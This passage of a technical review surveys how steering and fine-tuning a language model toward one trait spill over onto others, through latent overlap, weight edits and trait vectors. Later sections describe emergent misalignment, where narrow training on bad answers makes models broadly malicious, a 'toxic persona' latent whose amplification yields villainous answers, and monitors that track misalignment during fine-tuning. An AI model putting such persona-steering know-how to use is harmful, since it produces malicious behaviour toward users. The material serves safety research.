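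If the model and the judge respond to trait j exactly along that trait's steering direction, this sum reduces to the cosine prediction, and the latents add nothing. They help only if some parts of a direction matter more than others. Kocielnik and colleagues found that this can happen, since removing a small component sometimes eliminated most of a vector's effect.

A count of common latents can miss overlap, because separate latents may point in similar directions. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared latents that indicate a harmful response with latents that indicate the language of the prompt. For Hindi in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of latents in common between the top five of each kind was only 0.09. But when they averaged each harm latent's highest cosine with any of the language latents, they got 0.57. Unlike the other measures, this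 one isn't necessarily symmetric, because the result can depend on which set one starts from.

### Crowded latents and the cost of steering

Similar latents also affect how hard a model is to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected latents that fire more on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. They steered with one latent at a time and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this coefficient with how crowded the latent was, computed from the decoder's weights alone as the latent's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours.

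| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Rank correlation between crowding and coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,000 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,000 | −0.327 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,000 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,000 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,000 | −0.512 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,000 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131,000 | −0.220 |
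| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 32,000 | about 0.01 |

Crowded latents usually needed smaller coefficients, though less consistently in Llama. The table leaves out latents that never reached the threshold. Including them in Qwen3 gives a correlation of 0.275, which means crowded latents were more likely to fail there, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the Qwen3 autoencoder was trained. Even in Gemma, crowding predicts how the latents rank by coefficient but almost nothing about the coefficient's size.

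This is probably because steering with a latent also moves the activation along its neighbours. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents pointed about 3.4 times as strongly towards refusal as those of hard-to-steer latents. Close neighbours therefore help when they point towards the intended behaviour, but they could cause side effects when they don't.

Khan and colleagues left side effects to later work, and their results don't settle whether latents that overlap more with their neighbours have more of them. Suppose that raising refusal by 10 points takes a coefficient of 4 for a latent whose cosine with its neighbours is 0.15, and a coefficient of 2 for one whose cosine is 0.3. Both would then move the activation by 0.6 along their neighbours' directions. The second latent would have more side effects than the first at the same coefficient, but not at the same effect on refusal.

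Duan measured the side effects of steering a single latent by counting how many latents at a later layer changed noticeably. Across 300 latents in GPT-2-small, crowding had a rank correlation of 0.47 with this count. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was the size of a latent's direct effect on the output scores, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. Forecasts that combined several such statistics reached held-out correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 across four models. In Llama, steering latents that the forecast ranked as having few side effects changed about a quarter fewer later latents, relative to the effect on the output, than steering those it ranked as having many.

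These forecasts estimate how many latents will change, but not which ones. A developer worried about carelessness would need to know whether the affected latents relate to carelessness and whether changing them alters what the model writes.

### Steering the Big Five with latents

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used latents to steer personality in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They had the model write 12,000 status updates that expressed the Big Five traits to different degrees, then looked for the latents that differed most between high and low levels of each trait. Because they averaged the activations before encoding them, they may have missed latents that fire on only some of the updates. To strengthen a trait, they steered the model towards the latents that accompany it and away from those that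 accompany its opposite. They searched for the number of latents and the steering strengths that best balanced the trait's expression against accuracy on a test of general knowledge.

Extraversion needed 13 latents and conscientiousness needed 39, which limits the share they can have in common. Even if conscientiousness used all 13 extraversion latents, the two traits would share only 13 of 39 latents, or 1/3. Reporting the shared fraction of each trait's latents separately would be more informative. In this example, it would be 100% for extraversion and 33% for conscientiousness. This difference might help predict side effects of unequal size, but not of opposite sign.

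Courtis and Hu then had language models compare steered texts with unsteered ones. A trial counted as a success if the judge picked the steered text as showing more of the trait in more than 16 of 20 pairs. The success rate was 94% for conscientiousness and 92% for neuroticism, but only 50% for openness. When people were the judges, the success rate for openness was 30%.

None of these tests measures spillover, because Courtis and Hu scored only the trait they were steering. They expect other traits to change as well and suggest scoring all five during the search, which would also show whether a trait that needs more latents has more side effects.

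Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, steered the same model with just one latent per trait, using a different set of autoencoders. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposed reactions, each pair responding to one situation, and looked for latents that fired much more often on one side. They then steered with these candidates to see which changed the model's answers. Pushing the extraversion latent up raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and pushing it down lowered the share to 40%. The openness latent had little effect, with shares of 54% when pushed up and 52% when pushed down.

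Zhang and colleagues also report scores only for the target trait, but they tested a wide range of social abilities. Their five latents come from the autoencoders of five different layers, so no two traits share a latent and both overlap measures would be zero. Yet ethical competence was higher when they pushed either the agreeableness or the conscientiousness latent up rather than down, and both the extraversion and openness latents improved expressive skill. Traits can therefore affect the same behaviour without sharing a latent, at least when the edits are at different layers.

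### One latent, many behaviours

A single latent can change several behaviours. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), Kang, Wang and colleagues steered Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B with one latent at a time and scored 17 values. They chose latents that fired on the words "your values" in the prompt and multiplied their activations by 100. Each latent changed about four values on average, while prompts that gave the model a role changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. This suggests that steering single latents is more precise than role prompting, though a role prompt may simply be a stronger intervention. The same latent could also raise a value when the model played one role and lower it when the model played another.

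Kang and colleagues used the models' steered answers, rather than latent overlap, to build a directed graph of which values influence which others. When a latent changed one value in Llama, the values that the graph predicted would also change did so in 74% of cases, compared with 46% for the rest. In Gemma, the figures were 57% and 51%, so the graph was barely informative there.

The clearest example of a latent with broad effects comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the latents of GPT-4o before and after such training. From 2.1 million latents, they took the 1,000 whose activation had increased most, steered the original model with each, and kept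 the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

The strongest latent was a "toxic persona" latent, which activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several other latents concerned sarcasm. The directions of these latents were more similar to one another than those of random latents, but their effects differed. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Another, for sarcasm in fiction, had the strongest effect on absurd answers.

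Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such characters in pretraining, and that training on narrow bad answers then strengthens them. Because a character comes with a whole set of behaviours, the model becomes misaligned well beyond the subject of that training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise finds persona directions that recur across subject areas, and about 82% of this common structure lies outside the structure for writing style. If the directions for two traits both include the toxic persona latent, steering either could lead to illegal advice, even if the directions have nothing else in common. One such shared latent may matter more than ten shared latents for vocabulary, but the proportion of shared latents would weight them all equally.

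### The dictionary changes the answer

The number of latents that two traits share depends on the size of the dictionary, even when the language model stays the same. A latent for caution in a small dictionary may become two in a larger one, for example caution about health and caution about money. Suppose two traits have four latents each and share two of them. Their overlap, the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents, is 2/6, or 0.33. If one of the shared latents splits and each trait uses a different half, the overlap falls to 1/7, or 0.14. If both traits use both halves, it rises to 3/7, or 0.43.

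Splitting also affects which latents researchers select. Taking the highest-scoring latents can leave out similar ones that steer about as well, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). Two traits could then appear to have no latents in common because researchers selected one of two near-duplicates for the first trait and the other for the second.

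Larger dictionaries are also more crowded. In Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine between a latent and its closest neighbour was 0.39 with 16,000 latents and 0.55 with 65,000. A fixed cutoff for calling two latents similar would therefore not carry over between dictionary sizes, though Khan and colleagues found that relative crowding still predicted the harm from steering. When Duan quadrupled the size of the Llama dictionary, side effects remained predictable, but choosing the latents predicted to have the fewest side effects no longer reliably reduced them.

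Reconstruction error is harder to correct for. Two trait directions can overlap in e, the part the autoencoder misses, and comparing latents will not detect this. Mayne and colleagues note that in earlier studies, steering vectors rebuilt from latents often worked worse than the originals. Before using latents to forecast side effects, researchers should therefore steer with the rebuilt vector and check that it produces both the trait and the side effects of the original.

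### A test of latent overlap against spillover

The closest existing test concerns languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tried to reduce harmful answers to Vietnamese prompts by replacing the latents for harmful answers in Vietnamese with those for Chinese, and by removing the Vietnamese latents for harmless answers. They then measured how much of the output was still in Vietnamese.

| Model | Share of common latents | Average highest cosine between latents | Drop in Vietnamese lines, in percentage points |
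|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.111 | 0.223 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.428 | 0.809 | 61.3 |

Both measures put the models in the right order, but with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six, and the models differ in many other ways. A follow-up experiment is more convincing. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar used only safety latents perpendicular to the language latents, the output stayed almost entirely in Vietnamese, but the reduction in harmful answers was 12.4% instead of 20.4%. Removing overlap worked here, unlike in most experiments on personality, perhaps because the choice of language affects the next word more directly than a trait does.

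A test on traits could use existing measurements. Ong and colleagues have a matrix of side effects for Qwen2.5-7B, steered at layer 13, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar have trained autoencoders on every layer of the instruction-tuned version. If the matrix also comes from that version, researchers could encode the prompts behind each steering direction, subtract, and compute both overlap measures for every pair of behaviours without generating any new text. They would need to fix the number of latents per behaviour in advance so that they couldn't adjust it until the forecast looked good.

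The forecast should then predict the side effects of behaviours held out of the fit, as in Ong and colleagues' tests. Raw cosine explains 19.4% of the variance in this model, so the main question is how much latent overlap adds to cosine. The overlap measures have no sign, so they should first predict the size of each side effect. The forecast should also account for how easily each behaviour generally changes, which already predicts size fairly well.

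Pairs with a cosine near zero would be especially informative, because some, like the candid friend and the harsh critic, will share many latents whose contributions to the cosine cancel, while others will share almost none. If shared latents predict spillover that the cosine misses, editing one trait should change the other more in the pairs that share many latents. Repeating the comparison with a smaller and a larger dictionary would show whether the result depends on how the latents split.

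Shared latents could predict spillover well without causing it. To test for causation, researchers could remove the shared latents from a steering vector, rescale the vector so that the target trait changes as much as before, and measure the side effects again. As a control, they could remove unshared latents that contribute as much to the vector's length. If removing the shared latents reduced spillover much more, developers could use the list of shared latents to repair a steering vector as well as to forecast its effects. If the two removals had similar effects, any accurate forecasts would probably be due to something that accompanies shared latents, such as a common tendency to make answers longer.

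## Spillover from fine-tuning and weight edits

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but developers who want a lasting change of character usually alter them, either by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or by editing them directly. Overlap between trait directions in activation space can help predict the side effects of such changes only if changing the weights has a similar effect to steering. Some weight edits are exactly equivalent to steering.

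### A weight edit that amounts to steering

The MLP in each layer ends with a matrix M, which turns the MLP's internal activations a into the vector Ma that it adds to the residual stream. Suppose an editor adds to M a matrix of rank one, the product of a column u and a row qᵀ. The MLP's output becomes

(M + u qᵀ) a = M a + (q · a) u

The edit always steers the model along u, but its strength varies with the text the model is reading or writing, because q · a replaces the fixed coefficient α. To first order, the change in trait j is (q · a) r_j · (J u), so predicting spillover from the overlap between u and a trait direction requires the same assumptions as before.

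Any change to M is a sum of such terms. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) restricts the change to a chosen rank, so fine-tuning with one pushes the MLP's output along only a few fixed directions. Changes to the matrices that control attention are harder to describe this way because they can alter which tokens a layer takes information from.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, describe an edit of this type. They asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradients. The small model often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of space. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one productive and one looping in each, and computed a difference of means, u. It then changed 64 columns of M in each of two layers, replacing each column w with

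w − 6 (u · w) u

This altered 0.016% of the weights and raised accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Takehi and colleagues present this edit as a language model natively writing weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering whose strength depends linearly on the current activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the edit by training q, which they call a sensing vector, while keeping the direction fixed.

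For spillover, q matters as much as u. Two edits with the same u have the same cosine with every trait direction, yet one may act only on looping text and the other on all text. If q · a is close to zero in conversations where a trait would show, the edit will hardly change that trait, however much u overlaps with the trait's direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) chose q so that the edit would push looping text away from u by at least a set amount and push productive text by almost nothing. The edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and did about as well on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9%).

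Astra's edit also raised the model's score on a test of instruction following from 21.0% to 62.3%. The edit could have had this side effect without any overlap between the directions for mathematics and instruction following, because looping had been spoiling the model's answers on both tests.

### Adding and subtracting trained traits

A fine-tuned trait can also be represented as a vector of weight changes. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on text with a high or low level of each Big Five trait. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get ten vectors, which they could scale and add to the original model. When they added one vector at a time, the trait's questionnaire score correlated with the scaling coefficient at above 0.9. When they merged five vectors, one for each trait, the average correlation fell to 0.58.

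Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation to overlap, since they found cosines above 0.3 across the ten vectors. But part of the drop may come from the narrower range of scales they used for merged vectors, which was at most 0.4 each, compared with up to 2.0 for single vectors. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the vectors don't interfere with each other.

Their attempt to reduce the overlap is also hard to interpret. They set a random half of each vector's entries to zero and doubled the rest, which raised the average correlation to 0.65. On average, this halves the cosine between two vectors, because it doubles their squared lengths but leaves their dot product unchanged. The expected sum of the five vectors also stays the same, so if the model responded linearly to its weights, the procedure would only add noise. The improvement must therefore come from something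 other than removing a linear overlap.

What the vectors share is easier to see when Sun and colleagues subtract them from the original model. Subtracting a low-trait vector should raise the trait, and the paper's text reports that it did, but its table has all five scores below the original model's:

| Trait, scored from 1 to 5 | Original model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
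|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

This pattern would appear if the two vectors for a trait shared a component, so that they were c + d and c − d, where c is what both kinds of training teach and d is the trait itself. If effects add, the average of the last two columns gives the effect of removing c, and half their difference gives the effect of d. On this assumption, removing c lowers the scores by an average of 1.0 point, while d changes them by only 0.45. Sun and colleagues report that the edited models often gave disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, and they suggest that subtraction removes general conversational ability along with the trait. A cosine between two such vectors would mostly measure c.

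The training method affects how much the vectors overlap. In 2026, researchers trained ten low-rank adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. They used a teacher model to write both the preferred and the rejected answers, and instructed it to leave the other four traits unchanged. In weight space, each adapter that raised a trait had a negative cosine similarity with the adapter that lowered the same trait. All ten adapters changed their target trait more than the others, but no trait was completely independent.

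The researchers could scale these adapters, reverse them by multiplying by −1, and add them together. When they combined one that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion, the scores for both traits stayed close to what each adapter produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. The researchers suggest that high cosine similarities between some adapters may indicate shared behaviour, a reasonable but still untested guess.

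A control adapter trained with instructions not to change any of the five traits made the model wrongly apologise after mistaken criticism almost as often as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Some spillover therefore comes from the training procedure, and overlap between traits can't predict that part.

### Emergent misalignment and its shared direction

The largest side effects of fine-tuning come from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers can make a model broadly malicious. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI credit Betley and colleagues with discovering it in GPT-4o. Many traits seem to change together, so a shared component, such as a persona latent or a single direction, is an obvious possible cause.

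Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 for a single misalignment direction. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team computed a difference of means from a misaligned model's activations, and the resulting vector could induce or reduce misalignment. Directions from models trained on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

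Other work has found similarities between fine-tuned models in their weights and attention heads. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports high cosine similarity between the weight changes from fine-tuning on different narrow tasks. It also reports that models interpolated between two such tasks remained harmful. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction were the same in every fine-tuned model.

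If one direction caused misalignment in all these models, removing it should improve any of them, whichever model it came from. Li and colleagues tested this with training data in different formats. They extracted a direction from each fine-tuned model and averaged the cosines over all layers:

| Original model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
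| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The high cosines come from datasets in which a user asks for advice or an opinion and the model replies. Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46, so the extracted direction depends on the format as well as the harmful content.

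The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost perpendicular on average, so their overlap would not have predicted the increase. This is one pair of models, and removing random directions would help show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction. The result does rule out a single direction that can be extracted from any misaligned model and removed from any other to reduce misalignment.

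A shared direction doesn't make broad misalignment inevitable. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn a narrow bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned if training includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The broad solution has a lower loss than the narrow one and withstands perturbations better. Training may therefore spread the behaviour because the broad solution is easier to find.

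### Spillover onto similar prompts

Li and colleagues could predict fairly well which prompts would bring out the misalignment. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured each prompt's distance from the training data as one minus the cosine between the prompt's activations and the average activations of the training prompts, both taken from the original model. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

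The rank-one edit suggests a reason. Let g_t be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the MLP's output at training token t, and a_t the MLP's internal activations there. One step of ordinary gradient descent, with step size η, changes M by

ΔM = −η Σ g_t a_tᵀ

For new text with activations a, the MLP's output therefore changes by

ΔM a = −η Σ (a_t · a) g_t

Each training token acts as a sensing vector, so the push is larger on text whose activations resemble those from training. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and usually uses a more complicated update rule, but this gives some reason to expect the pattern Li and colleagues found.

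The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and used the layer that worked best. For the three advice datasets, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer were also closer to the training data, so that freedom could explain part of the result. The insecure code dataset did not have this problem.

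Distance also did not predict the effects of small changes to a prompt. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, answers could become much more or less evil, but the correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's evilness scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but finding it requires fine-tuning the model first.

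The similarity between prompts and training data is a form of overlap that predicts spillover before any training. It predicts which prompts will elicit harmful behaviour, whereas the overlap between two trait directions is supposed to predict which other traits will change.

### Tracking a change and forecasting it

Two claims about trait directions and fine-tuning need different evidence. The first is that a model's movement along a trait's direction during fine-tuning tracks the change in its behaviour. The second is that the overlap between two trait directions, measured before fine-tuning, predicts how much fine-tuning a model on one trait will change the other.

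The evidence for tracking is good if one measures movement along suitable directions. Comparing whole activations can miss large changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96, while the similarity between their sparse-autoencoder latents fell as low as 0.557.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted seven directions from each of four language models before fine-tuning: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. At regular checkpoints during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. They fitted a predictor of the misalignment rate to these seven measurements on four datasets and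 tested it on three others. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. With seven random directions instead, it missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

A single axis, on which harmlessness and helpfulness fell and power-seeking rose, accounted for 78.6% of the variance in these movements. Overlap between the trait directions does not fully explain this. The directions for desirable traits did have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with those for undesirable traits. But when Nghiem and colleagues corrected for this overlap by whitening the seven coordinates with the table of cosines, one axis still accounted for 67 to 98% of the variance in each model.

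Movement along this axis can be harmless. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far. Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on matched sets of dangerous and harmless answers about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless set produced 72% as much movement as the dangerous one but almost no misalignment. The full set of seven movements still separated the two cases well.

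These results support using the monitor to track misalignment but provide little evidence that it can forecast it. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor first raised an alarm at the checkpoint where misalignment crossed the threshold, so it mostly detected a change that had already happened. It also predicted an overall misalignment rate, and Nghiem and colleagues caution against treating the seven directions as separate measures of seven behaviours.

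No experiment appears to have tested the second claim directly for fine-tuning by measuring the cosines between traits, training each trait separately and predicting the changes in the others. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) proposes a mechanism that would make the claim true, in which strengthening one feature also strengthens nearby harmful features in proportion to their similarity. But the asymmetry that Hunter and colleagues found between spite and reasoning style is evidence against any forecast based on cosine alone.

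Overlap with a known persona may also be small even when training has a large effect. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice, using a sparse autoencoder variant that represents both models at once. The main latent for emergent misalignment had a cosine of 0.171 with a toxic persona direction. That is about ten times the typical value for random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions, but 97% of the latent's squared length is orthogonal to the persona direction.

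*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) comes closest to a successful forecast of spillover. It studies a defence that steers a model with a trait vector during fine-tuning to keep it from learning a harmful trait. Before training, the researchers measured the cosine between the training gradient and the directions for evil and sycophancy, with the defence switched on. The cosines suggested an asymmetry between the two vectors, with the evil vector protecting against both traits, and scores after training confirmed this asymmetry. The method isn't fully reliable, because the defence was sometimes weak even when the gradient was favourable. The cross-trait test also covered only two traits.

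The cosine between the evil and sycophancy directions could not have predicted that asymmetry. The gradient also depends on the training examples and on how the later layers respond to them. A developer who has the training data can compute the gradient before changing any weights, and would probably learn more about side effects from it than from the angles between traits alone.
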